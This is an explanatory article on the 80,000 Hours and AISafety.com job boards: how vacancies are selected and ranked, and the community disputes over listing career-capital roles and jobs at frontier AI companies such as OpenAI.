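# Curated AI safety job boards and the disputes over what they list

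## What the job boards are and how a vacancy gets listed

A curated job board is a public list of vacancies that its editors select by stated criteria. People who want to work in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI, are often told to start with two such boards. One belongs to 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit registered in England. The other is the jobs page of AISafety.com, a directory of courses, communities, funders and other resources for people entering the field.

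80,000 Hours is named after the rough number of working hours in a career. Besides the job board, it runs a website of career research, a podcast, a video channel, a free advising service and a headhunting service. It came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it remains one of the main ways people join that movement. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey said it was important in getting them involved, a higher share than for any other factor. It became independent of its parent charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation, in April 2025. Early that year it narrowed its main focus to helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks.

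This history matters because the editors choose vacancies based on the organisation's own view of which problems matter most. In the board's FAQ, 80,000 Hours argues that most of the people who will ever live are still to come, so a catastrophe that ended or permanently damaged humanity's prospects would be an enormous loss. It also argues that one more recruit usually adds less to a problem that many people already work on than to a neglected one. Someone who rejects either premise will disagree with some of the board's choices.

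### From a vacancy page to a listing

The staff first look for vacancies by regularly checking the job pages of organisations on a list they keep. They also hear about roles from outside experts, colleagues elsewhere in 80,000 Hours and the public, who can submit links through a form. The board covers only publicly advertised vacancies, so the staff don't consider posts that employers fill through personal contacts.

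Staff then review the vacancy. 80,000 Hours states that a reviewer normally spends less than a minute on the details of a role when both the organisation and the type of role are familiar. Reviewers often take longer over an unfamiliar organisation or a doubtful role, and they sometimes consult outside experts or colleagues who know the area. Staff then publish the roles that pass, using large language models to help condense each job description into bullet points.

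The volume of listings explains why each review takes only a minute. In 2019 the staff reviewed about 20,000 listings and published about 1,000, or one in twenty, with one person working mainly on the board. By 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, the board was publishing 5,498 vacancies a year. At the 2019 ratio, that would require about 110,000 reviews, which at a minute each would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a full working year for one person. The ratio may well have changed, and the organisation has also automated much of the work. In 2025 it reported that over two years it had more than halved the staff time the board needs.

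The staff assess a familiar employer mostly before a vacancy appears. They already have a view of the organisation and of what people in such a role do there, so they look at the vacancy quickly to catch exceptions. A new organisation must first reach the editors through a submission or a recommendation, and they then examine it more slowly. This process uses a small team efficiently, but it can miss changes at a familiar organisation. A reviewer who spends less than a minute on a job description is unlikely to discover that a team has lost its purpose or its influence.

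80,000 Hours acknowledges that evaluating roles is difficult and that its time and expertise are limited. It asks readers to treat a listing as a positive signal and the absence of one as neutral. It thinks there is a good chance that a given reader's best option is not on the board.

### The two listing criteria

A role qualifies if it offers a chance to contribute directly to solving one of the problems that 80,000 Hours treats as most pressing, or to build career capital, which 80,000 Hours defines as the "skills, experience, knowledge, connections and credentials" that let someone work on those problems later. Many listed roles offer both.

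In AI, the first criterion requires distinguishing safety roles from capabilities roles. A safety role is a job whose main purpose is to reduce the risks of AI. Examples are alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually intend, and testing models for dangerous abilities. Some definitions also include information security, on the grounds that a stolen model is dangerous no matter who has it. A capabilities role is a job whose main effect is to make AI models more powerful or to sell them more widely. Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable models, hire for both, often in the same week and under similar job titles.

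The editors therefore have to sort these companies' vacancies one by one. Conor Barnes, who manages the board, has written in Effective Altruism Forum comments (collected as *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*) that it does not post capabilities roles at frontier AI companies and aims for jobs that can make a real contribution to safety. He added that the team is fallible and welcomes reports of jobs that are "safety in name only". 80,000 Hours also maintains that a listing endorses the role and not the organisation, a position that later became the centre of a dispute.

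The second criterion covers a much wider range of work, since an employer with no connection to AI safety can still offer good training for it. Barnes gives the examples of learning about policy at a think tank and gaining AI security experience at a cybersecurity organisation. The board tags these roles "Career development", and users can tick a box on its front page, 80,000 Hours' *Jobs*, to exclude them. The remaining listings may still include many jobs that the editors value chiefly for the later work they lead to. According to the FAQ, career capital is also a primary benefit of entry-level and junior posts directly within a problem area, and the board lists those posts under the problem.

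A change in July 2026 shows how much weight the second criterion carries. In 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager announced that it would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The manager attributed the change to the pace of AI progress. The manager now thought it quite plausible that transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did or more, would arrive within five years, and concluded that experienced people would do far more good by working on it.

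Entry-level and junior roles in the same three areas stayed, and the manager planned to loosen the criteria for them slightly. The argument for keeping them is that they build career capital. Many global health and animal welfare charities with roots in EA train their staff to weigh outcomes by their probability and to be calibrated, which means holding beliefs with no more confidence than one's record justifies. 80,000 Hours considers both habits very valuable in work on transformative AI, and hopes that people who take these jobs will later move into it. The manager acknowledged that the organisations offering the jobs see their primary value differently, since a malaria charity, for example, presumably hires an analyst to help fight malaria.

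80,000 Hours continues to list roles at all levels of seniority in biosecurity, nuclear security, EA community building and macrostrategy (the study of large questions about humanity's long-term direction). The manager described the whole arrangement as an impact "bar". The bar excludes some roles that would be the best available choice for a particular person, which 80,000 Hours accepts so that it can tell its audience clearly which options it thinks are best.

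### What users see first

The board publishes thousands of roles each year, so their order matters nearly as much as which roles are included. Users can choose among four orders. "New" sorts by day of publication, and the editors' ratings affect the order within each day. "Closing" sorts by deadline. "Recent Ranked" and "Ranked" combine a listing's age with the editors' rating of it. 80,000 Hours publishes the formulas for both, which are adapted from an old formula used by Hacker News, a technology forum that also needs to keep good items visible without letting them block new ones.

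Recent Ranked: score = (rating + 1) / (workdays since posting)^1.8 × 1000

Ranked: score = (rating + 1) / (workdays since posting)^1.1 × 1000

The factor of 1000 only makes the numbers easier to read. Without the added 1, a role rated zero would score zero however new it was. The exponent matters most because it sets how fast a listing's score falls with age. Under Recent Ranked, a listing's score falls to about 29% of its previous value when its age doubles, and under Ranked it falls to about 47%.

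In an invented example, one role has a rating of 1 and was listed two workdays ago, and another has a rating of 9 and was listed six workdays ago. Under Recent Ranked, the newer role scores 2 / 2^1.8 × 1000, or about 574, and the older one scores 10 / 6^1.8 × 1000, or about 397. The newer role comes first, even though the editors rated it much lower. Under Ranked, the two roles score about 933 and 1,393, so the older one comes first.

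In the formulas, ratings of 9 and 1 give numerators of 10 and 2, a ratio of five. The higher-rated role therefore stays ahead until it is about 2.4 times as old as the other under Recent Ranked (5^(1/1.8)), or about 4.3 times as old under Ranked (5^(1/1.1)). In the example, the older listing is three times as old as the newer one, so it is ahead under Ranked but behind under Recent Ranked.

Recent Ranked works well for someone who visits every few days, because it brings up fresh vacancies and keeps the better ones near the top for a few extra days. It works badly for occasional visitors, because someone returning after a month would see last week's middling roles above the best roles from three weeks ago, some of which may still be open. Under Ranked, a role rated 9 that has been up for twenty workdays still appears above a role rated 1 that has been up for five. 80,000 Hours does not state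 in its FAQ which of the four orders new visitors get by default, so it is not possible to tell from the formulas alone what most people see.

To improve on this system, the organisation began in 2025 to tag the roles it considers most important as "highlighted", which users can now filter for, and to test sorting methods that weigh relevance as well as date. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 reports that the team tested alternative ranking algorithms in the fourth quarter and that the existing one performed best. The update covers the test in one sentence, without describing the alternatives or how performance was measured. If performance was measured in clicks, the result shows only that users click more under the existing order, which doesn't mean they find better jobs. In the same quarter the team launched a trial version of a personal portal with job recommendations.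 As more people use the portal, the common list and its formulas will have less effect on what each of them sees.

### AISafety.com and its source

AISafety.com is a much smaller operation. Its project lead, Søren Elverlin, founded a Danish AI safety association in 2016 and bought the domain name the following year. The site opened in May 2024 as a "list of lists" that gathers scattered resources in one place. Elverlin covered its very small budget himself, and volunteers contributed a great deal of labour. A more recent source, a development copy of the site's *About us* page, lists one full-time and one part-time salary, more than thirty volunteers, and about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker concerned with humanity's long-term survival. Bryce Robertson manages the project. AI Safety Quest, which holds guidance calls with newcomers to the field, has reported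 that its guides share the site more often than any other resource.

At launch, the AISafety.com team pulled its jobs from the 80,000 Hours board, according to the credits in its May 2024 announcement. A team of that size could hardly review tens of thousands of vacancies a year, and 80,000 Hours makes reuse easy by offering all its listings as a spreadsheet. The two standard recommendations therefore relied on the same editorial decisions. A job seeker who found a role on both sites learned nothing from the second listing, and an employer that 80,000 Hours had overlooked did not get another chance at AISafety.com.

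The arrangement probably still held in March 2026. A development copy of AISafety.com's *Jobs* page from that month lists many AI safety jobs, at organisations such as Apollo Research, FAR AI and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also lists openings for a Salesforce administrator at GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, a scientist for plant-based products at the Good Food Institute and a procurement intern for One Acre Fund in Malawi. Editors choosing independently for an AI safety site would have little reason to pick these three, but they fit the wider remit that 80,000 Hours had before July 2026. The page also sorts jobs into junior (1–4 years), mid (5–9) and senior (10 or more), the same bands that Barnes used when counting roles on the 80,000 Hours board, and its oldest entry is an invitation to get career advice from 80,000 Hours. This evidence is not conclusive, because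 a development copy can differ from the public site and AISafety.com also invites visitors to suggest listings.

*The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, which lists jobs, fellowships, internships and courses, says it takes most of its entries from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, a separate careers organisation with its own job board. AI Safety Fundamentals, a programme of introductory courses on the field, closed its own AI safety job board and kept only a newsletter with a handful of opportunities chosen by the course team. Its page *Working on AI Safety* refers readers instead to the larger 80,000 Hours board, which it says has a wider range of opportunities in the field. Its careers guide, *Working in technical AI Safety*, makes the same recommendation.

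## Early complaints: unlabelled career-building roles and non-safety jobs at AI companies

Several other lists copy the 80,000 Hours board or send readers to it, so a misunderstanding about its listings can spread well beyond its own users. Two critics argued before July 2024 that readers did misunderstand the listings. Yonatan Cale, an active member of the EA community, objected that readers could not tell which roles the editors had chosen mainly for career capital. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the leading AI companies, objected that the board presented ordinary product and support jobs at those companies as AI safety work.

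### Cale's complaint about career capital

Cale's post appeared on 21 September 2022, according to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours* topic page. Cale had always thought the board was a list of high-impact jobs, but had recently learned that some roles were listed mainly to build career capital. The board already stated this in a large heading, which Cale had not noticed in years of use.

Cale ran a Twitter poll aimed at the EA community to find out how common this was. Cale told voters that the board mixed impactful jobs with career-capital jobs and gave no way to tell them apart, then asked whether they had known this and whether it was important. Of 140 votes, 77 (55%) were for "didn't know" and "important". The other three combinations got about 15% each, so "didn't know" and "important" each drew roughly 70% of voters in total.

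These percentages can't be applied to all the board's users. The 140 voters chose to take part, and people whom the news surprised or annoyed had more reason to vote. The poll's wording also presented the problem as a fact before asking whether it mattered. Still, if the voters answered honestly, nearly a hundred people who followed EA discussions had missed a message in the page's main heading. Visitors who arrive from a search engine have probably read less of 80,000 Hours' other advice, so there is little reason to think they understood the board better.

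Cale was most worried about jobs at organisations that might do harm. In its FAQ at the time, 80,000 Hours defended such listings by saying that an employee might gain career capital or improve the organisation from the inside. Cale replied that the employer's job description doesn't mention improving the organisation, so an applicant who is unaware of that aim will do the job as described and advance whatever the organisation was already doing. Many of the board's readers had also found it through search results and marketing, without much involvement in EA, and Cale would not have chosen them to reform an organisation. Cale thought it was a complicated question whether even a well-prepared insider does more good than harm, and that it needed open discussion.

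Cale accepted that a person might sometimes be right to take a harmful job to do more good, but thought it wrong to send other people into one without telling them. One of Cale's examples was an engineer who already has plenty of career capital from a good company and now wants to do something useful. The engineer picks an AI company from the board, unaware that the editors listed it as a place to build skills. The company then gets a skilled employee who gains little new from the job.

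Some commenters thought Cale was asking too much, because the board covered hundreds of jobs in many fields and its reviewers were generalists. One commenter doubted that people who couldn't judge a listing for themselves would make good career choices anyway, and worried about encouraging them to defer to 80,000 Hours. Others answered that choosing a job and doing it well take different skills. An excellent software engineer may have no talent for judging whether an AI company does more for safety or for capabilities, and may want a curated board for that reason. A younger reader was grateful for the career-capital roles and wanted them kept, with labels if necessary.

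80,000 Hours agreed that it had communicated poorly, but it resisted separating its two reasons for listing a role, impact and career capital. Niel Bowerman, who directed the job board, had written that it wasn't feasible to estimate how much each reason contributed to a listing. Kush Kan, the board's new product manager, explained that very few roles clearly belonged in just one category. He said the roles that the team thought most impactful were also excellent for career capital, and a great person could achieve a lot even in a job that mostly offered training. The balance depends partly on who takes the job, which the editors cannot know in advance.

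That is a good reason not to publish a numerical score, but a weaker reason to avoid a rough label, because the editors must have had some purpose in mind when they listed each role. A commenter made this point and proposed labelling each role as mainly for impact, mainly for career capital, or both. Another said employers might resent the suggestion that their jobs were useful only as preparation for something else. Cale thought employers outside EA would hardly mind, and might even be pleased to hear that people learned a lot working for them.

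Kan planned to mark the employers that 80,000 Hours recommended most highly, rewrite the board's tagline, link each employer to its EA Forum page and put a feedback form on the front page. The team had already revised the FAQ. Cale welcomed the plan to mark top employers but expected little from the new wording, because people don't read FAQs, and suggested that staff watch users browse the site without prompting them. Cale also wanted a public place to argue that a particular employer was doing harm, since staff can overlook a private message and other applicants never see it.

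By September 2023 the team had adopted a rough label for career-capital roles, with a filter on the board and a "Career development" tag on the listings. On 11 September Cale added a note to the post saying these changes had mostly resolved the criticism.

On 20 August 2026, Cale added another note saying that the board looked misleading again. Visitors could still find out that some roles weren't directly focused on the most pressing problems, but only from what Cale called a tiny submenu. Cale did not remember whether the filter had been easier to see in 2023. Barnes replied that the feature was not hidden, since each of these listings carries the tag and the explanation also appears in the problem-area menu, which users often open. The disagreement depends on how many visitors notice the tag or the menu, but neither cited figures on this.

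The tag also doesn't cover some of the roles Cale had in mind. Someone who filters out "Career development" will presumably still see the junior posts the board lists under a problem area, including those it kept in July 2026 largely for their career capital.

Cale's objection about improving organisations from the inside has led to less change. In the June 2026 version of its FAQ, 80,000 Hours still gives improving an organisation from the inside as a possible reason for listing a role at a harmful one. It thinks people should almost never take a role that directly causes a lot of harm, and should take other roles at a harmful organisation only if they are significantly better than the alternatives. This is partly because the job may change a person's values, and because the person may unintentionally signal support for harmful work. Applicants can read this in the FAQ, but the "Career development"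 tag covers only the training. Neither Barnes nor the FAQ mentions a similar tag for roles where the editors hope the applicant will change the employer.

### Ellen's complaint about AI companies

This matters most when the employer is a frontier AI company. In May 2023 Ellen wrote privately to 80,000 Hours about vacancies at OpenAI and Anthropic that its job board listed under AI safety, and later published the letter in a comment on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024). At the top of the board, 80,000 Hours described its listings as "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems". OpenAI was hiring an IT support engineer to look after Mac computers, the local network and audiovisual equipment, and a full-stack software engineer to build and deploy AI products. Anthropic was hiring a technical product manager to prototype new services,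 and a "prompt engineer and librarian" to document good ways of using its models on customers' tasks.

Ellen argued that applicants would take such jobs believing they were helping with safety, and guessed that half or more of the board's broad audience knew little about the two companies' history. In the letter, Ellen also raised the problem of safety-washing, in which a company presents ordinary product or capabilities work as safety work to look responsible. Ellen expected the companies to use their safety research to attract idealistic engineers and fend off stricter rules, while the board sent them talented people who would help them grow.

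Staff removed one listing, a full-stack job on a human data team, because it looked more focused on capabilities than the advertisement originally entered in their system. Little else changed. On 7 February 2024 Ellen publicly made the broader claim that even technical safety research at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind does more harm than good. Ellen argued that safety researchers cannot keep up with colleagues who are making the models more complex, that safety techniques also help turn models into products, and that managers under competitive pressure can reassign safety researchers to other work.

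Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied the same day. The organisation disagreed about safety research, and Hilton added that for some readers the best career step could be a job at one of these companies "even in non-safety roles". Hilton called this the core reason for listing such jobs, so at least some of the listings Ellen had taken for sorting errors were deliberate. But a reader who found an IT support job listed under AI safety could not have known that, which was also Cale's complaint.

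Barnes followed up five days later to say that staff had restored links to an 80,000 Hours article on whether to work at leading AI companies. The board's descriptions of those companies had included the links since June 2023, but staff had accidentally removed them a few weeks earlier while making other changes to the database. Staff had also taken down the prompt engineer and librarian role, a job title Ellen had named nine months earlier, because they had concluded that it fell below the current bar.

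Ellen thanked Barnes for being open. A few days earlier, Ellen had asked whether 80,000 Hours knew how many applicants read the article before clicking through to the employer's page, and Barnes's reply gave no number. Staff did not notice the links were missing until Ellen complained, so they almost certainly weren't tracking how many people used them.

Other commenters argued that the companies need safety-minded employees. Derek Shiller replied to Ellen that even a safety role with little influence could be worth taking. Someone in that role could follow what a leading company is doing and use that knowledge later. Colleagues who build the models might take the risks more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried. The employee could also blow the whistle on reckless behaviour, and would already be in place if the company's internal politics changed. Ellen called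 whistleblowing the crux, and did not know of any researcher at these companies who had done it at the time.

On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on the same post, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, extended the argument to capabilities roles. The commenter argued that if a safety-minded engineer turns the job down, the company will hire someone about as good who worries less about safety, and that managers may find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than someone whose whole job is safety. Another commenter asked Hilton about a halo effect, in which a recommendation from 80,000 Hours may improve a company's reputation because people know 80,000 Hours as an organisation that wants to do good.

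The argument for placing insiders at AI companies applies to people who already understand the risks and intend to act on that understanding. It doesn't justify sending applicants who believe the company's account of itself. If 80,000 Hours lists a support job hoping to place a concerned employee at the company, it needs to reach people who are already concerned or explain the purpose to everyone else. The article Barnes had linked again was 80,000 Hours' main attempt to explain it.

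### The advice on working at AI companies

Hilton wrote the original version of the 80,000 Hours article now titled *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), and told Ellen that the board listed only roles consistent with the article's considerations. In June 2023, 80,000 Hours' overall recommendation was "it's complicated". A careful leading company could study safety on the most capable models, warn others of dangers and set standards for the industry, while a careless or unlucky one could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed reasonably inclined towards safety, but 80,000 Hours was not confident enough to recommend any of them over the others.

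The main defence of non-safety roles was that they build career capital, meaning skills, contacts and reputation. Hilton argued that this usually matters more than the work itself, because a junior employee has little effect on the world, good or bad. But 80,000 Hours also judged that broadly advancing AI capabilities was "probably harmful", because faster progress leaves less time to deal with the risks. It still guessed that it was right to recommend non-safety roles sometimes, but said it could easily change its mind.

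Two surveys of people with relevant expertise informed this version. In one, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to roles that also advance capabilities, and 11 responded. Because 80,000 Hours chose people it knew to hold a range of views, the answers set out the arguments on each side but aren't evidence of what most experts believed.

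One respondent estimated that one more person working on capabilities would add only 1/6,000 to the total harm, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021. The respondent thought that what that person learned would probably benefit safety much more. The fraction depends heavily on the comparison group, though. If, hypothetically, 300 engineers were training the most capable models, one more would add 1/300, or twenty times as much. The respondent also noted that the argument does not apply to large actors such as major labs or funders. A job board that steers many applicants is arguably closer to a large actor than to a single job seeker.

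The 2023 article did advise readers to avoid work that makes training very large models more efficient unless they felt "awesome" about the company as a force for good, and it said that marketing, commercialisation and fundraising roles were somewhat likely to be harmful. But in February 2024 Ellen found a product research engineering role on the board, which is hard to reconcile with the warning about commercialisation.

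In May 2024, 80,000 Hours decided to revise the article because events over the previous year had made it more concerned about working at these companies. It published the new version, which drew on a third survey, that August. Its recommendation was still "it's complicated", but it now said that the vast majority of jobs at frontier AI companies mainly help the company succeed and speed up progress towards transformative AI. It advised readers to avoid these jobs unless they greatly trusted the company's leadership and structures. The jobs it listed included product, sales, HR and operations, which covered much of the work that Ellen had objected to in 2023.

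80,000 Hours had suggested in 2023 that a good employee could become part of a company's "conscience", but in the revision it said that influencing the company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a role there, though it could be a bonus. It also rejected the argument that taking a harmful job does no extra damage because someone else would do it anyway. A company normally offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, the successful applicant will probably do more harm than the runner-up. This contradicts the LessWrong commenter's case for capabilities roles, although that commenter also expected a safety-minded employee to influence colleagues.

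80,000 Hours continued to rate the career capital from these companies among the best available for AI safety, but gave more attention to the drawbacks. High pay can make it hard to leave, and governments or independent evaluators may distrust a former employee who still owns shares in the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. The revised article pointed to a growing number of alternatives, such as government institutes and nonprofit research groups, where people can build similar skills with less risk of doing harm.

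A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, a July 2025 announcement of a video channel, thought that the article still left a lot out. The commenter believed that ethically motivated people who might have accepted academic salaries had been told it was acceptable to join the companies, and that this had weakened academia as an independent critic and adviser to governments. The commenter asked 80,000 Hours to flag the high-risk roles or list them separately. Cale had made a similar request about career-capital roles three years earlier.

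The September 2026 copy of the article lists August 2024 as its last substantial update, with only small edits since. In it, 80,000 Hours still writes that the companies could build highly powerful general AI "potentially in the next few decades". But in July 2026 the board's manager thought transformative AI could quite plausibly arrive within five years. A shorter timeline strengthens the article's main argument against these jobs, because losing time matters more when less of it is left. It also weakens the career-capital argument for them, because a junior employee has fewer years to use that capital.

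80,000 Hours has also begun to address people who already work at these companies. Its page for OpenAI staff, *What should you do next?*, urges them to use their expertise and influence while they still have them, and offers advice. The page gives three examples. Current employees raised concerns about OpenAI's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who led governance work there, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Leung and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI before they did the work the page highlights, so their examples support the argument that these jobs build career capital better than the argument for changing a company from the inside.

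## The July 2024 call to remove OpenAI and the listing policy since

The earlier complaints were about how 80,000 Hours sorted and labelled individual roles. On 3 July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong and posts there as Raemon, asked it to remove OpenAI from its job board altogether. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024), Arnold also asked similar EA organisations to stop promoting jobs at OpenAI, and wanted the company excluded from the organisation fair at EA Global, an EA conference series.

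### Arnold's case against OpenAI

Arnold relied mainly on four pieces of evidence. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it then had to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. According to Arnold, OpenAI came nowhere near providing that much, and it disbanded the team when Jan Leike, one of its leaders, left. Arnold also pointed to OpenAI's wide use of agreements that barred departing staff from criticizing the company or mentioning the agreements themselves. An earlier group of safety researchers had left without criticizing OpenAI publicly, but Arnold gave their silence little weight, guessing that most of them had signed these agreements.

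The third piece of evidence came from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who said the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, had misinformed the board about safety processes, and had lied to other directors to get her removed. Finally, several former employees, including Leike and Kokotajlo, had said that OpenAI's safety culture did not seem on track to handle AGI. Some had told Arnold this privately.

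80,000 Hours discussed many of the same issues in its August 2024 article on working at AI companies, but more cautiously. It described the shortfall in computing power as reported and Altman's dishonesty as alleged by the board.

Arnold objected to a job board sending newcomers to OpenAI, since most would have neither a plan for dealing with the company's culture nor the ability to keep their own judgement under pressure. Arnold thought some people with both might do good there. In the comments, however, Arnold doubted that even someone in the top 1% of the EA community would be good enough at handling the culture and pressure, and thought the very few who were would rarely find their jobs through a board. Arnold had no objection to 80,000 Hours publishing articles that helped readers weigh the decision, but thought the existing one needed revising.

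Arnold was less sure about removing security jobs. One argument for keeping them, which Arnold found somewhat plausible, was that a well-protected model is harder to steal whatever the company's culture is like. The case for removing even these jobs was that OpenAI had exploited the EA community, which should now put pressure on the company and let it find its own security staff. Arnold also opposed listing jobs at Anthropic but thought the case "somewhat less clear", and guessed that a disclaimer explaining the reasons for scepticism would be enough for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

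Arnold thought OpenAI could regain good standing, but only by making sacrifices that a company merely trying to look responsible would be unlikely to make. Altman's departure would count for a lot, but a new safety team or an apology from him would not. Arnold would also reconsider if other senior leaders admitted what the company had done, held Altman accountable and explained what evidence would make them change their plans for building larger models. Arnold thought OpenAI was unlikely to meet such strict conditions. In October 2024 someone asked on LessWrong what more OpenAI would have to do to get its vacancies taken off the job board.

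### Whether to trust a job description

Barnes replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI prioritising existential safety, but that he did not see the board as endorsing organisations. He said it existed to help people find roles that met its two criteria, including some at organisations whose mission he disagreed with.

He also said that staff had already restricted the OpenAI listings after the previous month's news stories. They had dropped roles with a looser connection to safety and now posted only information security and direct safety jobs, a small percentage of what the company advertised. This was a change from February, when Hilton had defended listing some non-safety roles. Barnes argued that even a reckless company would want to keep its models from leaking to competitors, and that the world benefits if it succeeds. He thought safety researchers could do very important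 work there even if they had little political power and were a lower priority than capabilities teams.

Arnold asked how Barnes would recognise a capabilities job that OpenAI had labelled as alignment. Arnold gave the example of a research post in the company's Alignment Science group. In the advertisement, OpenAI mentioned alignment experiments but also sought people who wanted to push the limits of what language models could do. Arnold thought there was a 60% chance that this was mainly a capabilities role.

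Barnes answered that he had been moving towards judging roles by their team. He was excited about people joining Alignment Science, whose stated aim was to make AI systems follow human intent even when people could no longer supervise them directly. He also supported the Preparedness team, which tracks catastrophic risks from advanced models. He was less sure about Safety Systems, where safety work might blend into product work, and said the board should perhaps list fewer of its roles. He did not expect any of the team descriptions to be straightforward lies. It would count against listing a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year or changed its stated goal to focus less on safety. He would also reconsider Alignment Science if its research did not match its description.

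Arnold thought the descriptions could mislead without being lies. Researchers who improve today's models might be learning how to control much stronger ones, or they might wrongly believe they are. The company might also call the work alignment because it sounds good. An outsider would find it hard to tell these cases apart.

There was already some evidence that OpenAI's safety researchers were doing the work in their job descriptions. A LessWrong commenter on Arnold's post pointed to two recent OpenAI papers. One used sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding recognisable concepts inside a model, and the other was on scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems on tasks that people struggle to check. The commenter thought both were obviously attempts at safety research, and said that people hired for such work had basically not ended up on product or capabilities teams against their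 will.

By March 2026 the three teams' situations were harder to compare. In its company profile *OpenAI*, 80,000 Hours listed Preparedness, Safety Systems, Governance and Security among the teams working on safety and governance. It did not list Alignment Science, the team Arnold had questioned most closely, and gave no reason. That team may have been dissolved, renamed or merged into another.

OpenAI's Preparedness team was still hiring in 2026, and its stated goal was still safety. That year *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* advertised a job there forecasting catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and another on preparing for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. These listings meet Barnes's condition about stated goals, but they don't resolve Arnold's doubts about whether OpenAI describes its own jobs reliably. Published research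 would be better evidence. The 80,000 Hours profile links to OpenAI's own accounts of its Preparedness and alignment teams, but doesn't assess what either team has produced.

Even a good publication record would answer only part of the objection. A LessWrong commenter named Elizabeth defined a genuine safety role as one where any qualified person would advance safety faster than capabilities, and thought OpenAI almost certainly had none. She later accepted that its researchers might produce theoretical work that others could use, but did not expect the company to slow down for safety. She also expected many safety staff to end up doing more capabilities work, because the line between the two is not always obvious and a new engineer can refuse a manager only so many times. A friend of hers had worked at OpenAI, confident of doing good alignment research, but a few months after leaving was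 aghast at concerns they had previously dismissed.

Barnes's conditions would catch a team that did no safety research, but could easily miss one whose research the company ignored or gave too few resources. The superalignment team had an explicit safety goal. The main complaint was that OpenAI had not given the team the computing power it had promised, which an applicant could not have learned from a job description.

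### What a listing implies

Many commenters raised the halo effect again and doubted that readers would separate a role from its employer. One commenter said that endorsing a role also implies some confidence in the organisation, because even a well-designed safety job achieves little if managers withhold the resources it needs.

OpenAI's card on the board did little to correct this impression. It described OpenAI as a leading company with teams working on alignment, policy and security, linked to the 80,000 Hours article, and added that OpenAI was the subject of news stories "relating to their safety work". A commenter objected that if the last sentence referred to the departure of many safety staff, it was misleading and far too positive. Barnes agreed that it needed to be more concrete. He had posted it while events were still unfolding and neglected to update it.

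Staff then changed the wording. Arnold called the new version better but still insufficient, and suggested replacing "leading" with "frontier", which gives the company less status, and telling applicants to judge for themselves whether each role was net positive. Linda, an AI safety community builder, had gone further on LessWrong, considering a boycott of 80,000 Hours until it added warning labels. Another participant worried that such threats would put its staff on the defensive and make open discussion harder.

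One commenter doubted that any disclaimer could work, and asked Barnes who would do good work at OpenAI but need the board to find the job. The commenter argued that OpenAI is the most publicised AI company in the world, so anyone capable of useful safety work there presumably knows that it is hiring. In the commenter's view, the board would mainly influence undecided people, by making the job look approved. A warning might even make the role seem more important, since readers would wonder why else 80,000 Hours would list something so dangerous.

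The listings could help someone who already wants to work at OpenAI but can't tell which of its many vacancies matter for safety. The board could steer that person away from a product job. This works only if the reader knows that the editors have rejected most of the company's roles, so it is a reason to keep the listings only if the warning is easy to see.

Another commenter proposed splitting the board in two. One section would list only organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to stand behind, where a new employee could simply help the employer succeed. The other, preferably under a different brand, would list any role that might do good. The commenter would have changed their mind if a survey had found that fewer than 10% of users took listings as some endorsement of the organisation, but nobody in the discussion had such a survey. Cale's poll had asked about a different misunderstanding,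 concerning career capital.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was wary of designing the board around unsophisticated readers. He wanted 80,000 Hours to recommend whichever jobs it thought best and be frank about the employers. He compared it to a rating agency, which fails at its main task if it can't give bad ratings. Many people had trusted what the EA community said about Sam Bankman-Fried and his cryptocurrency exchange FTX before it collapsed in 2022, and Habryka thought this had caused enormous harm. The commenter who had proposed two sections largely agreed with the comparison but preferred courteous wording, partly because a company might treat new employees as hostile if their adviser had publicly called it a hostile place to work. Habryka thought withholding important information for this reason would be giving in to a threat.

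The two then drafted descriptions of OpenAI. Habryka compared working there to joining a large tobacco company hoping to make its products less harmful, and advised against any job outside safety or security. The other commenter was willing to keep the tobacco comparison but not to state flatly that OpenAI was responsible for substantial harm, because they were less certain of it.

### The objection to every frontier AI company

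The psychologist Geoffrey Miller responded in July 2025 to 80,000 Hours' announcement of a video channel about AI by asking why the organization still advertised jobs at any company developing AGI. Miller reported seeing dozens of positions at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including some in capabilities development, lobbying and "propaganda". Even the safety jobs seemed to Miller to be for public relations.

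Barnes asked which listings Miller meant, since the board's policy was not to post capabilities roles at frontier companies. Miller did not name any in reply, so the exchange doesn't show whether staff were breaking that policy.

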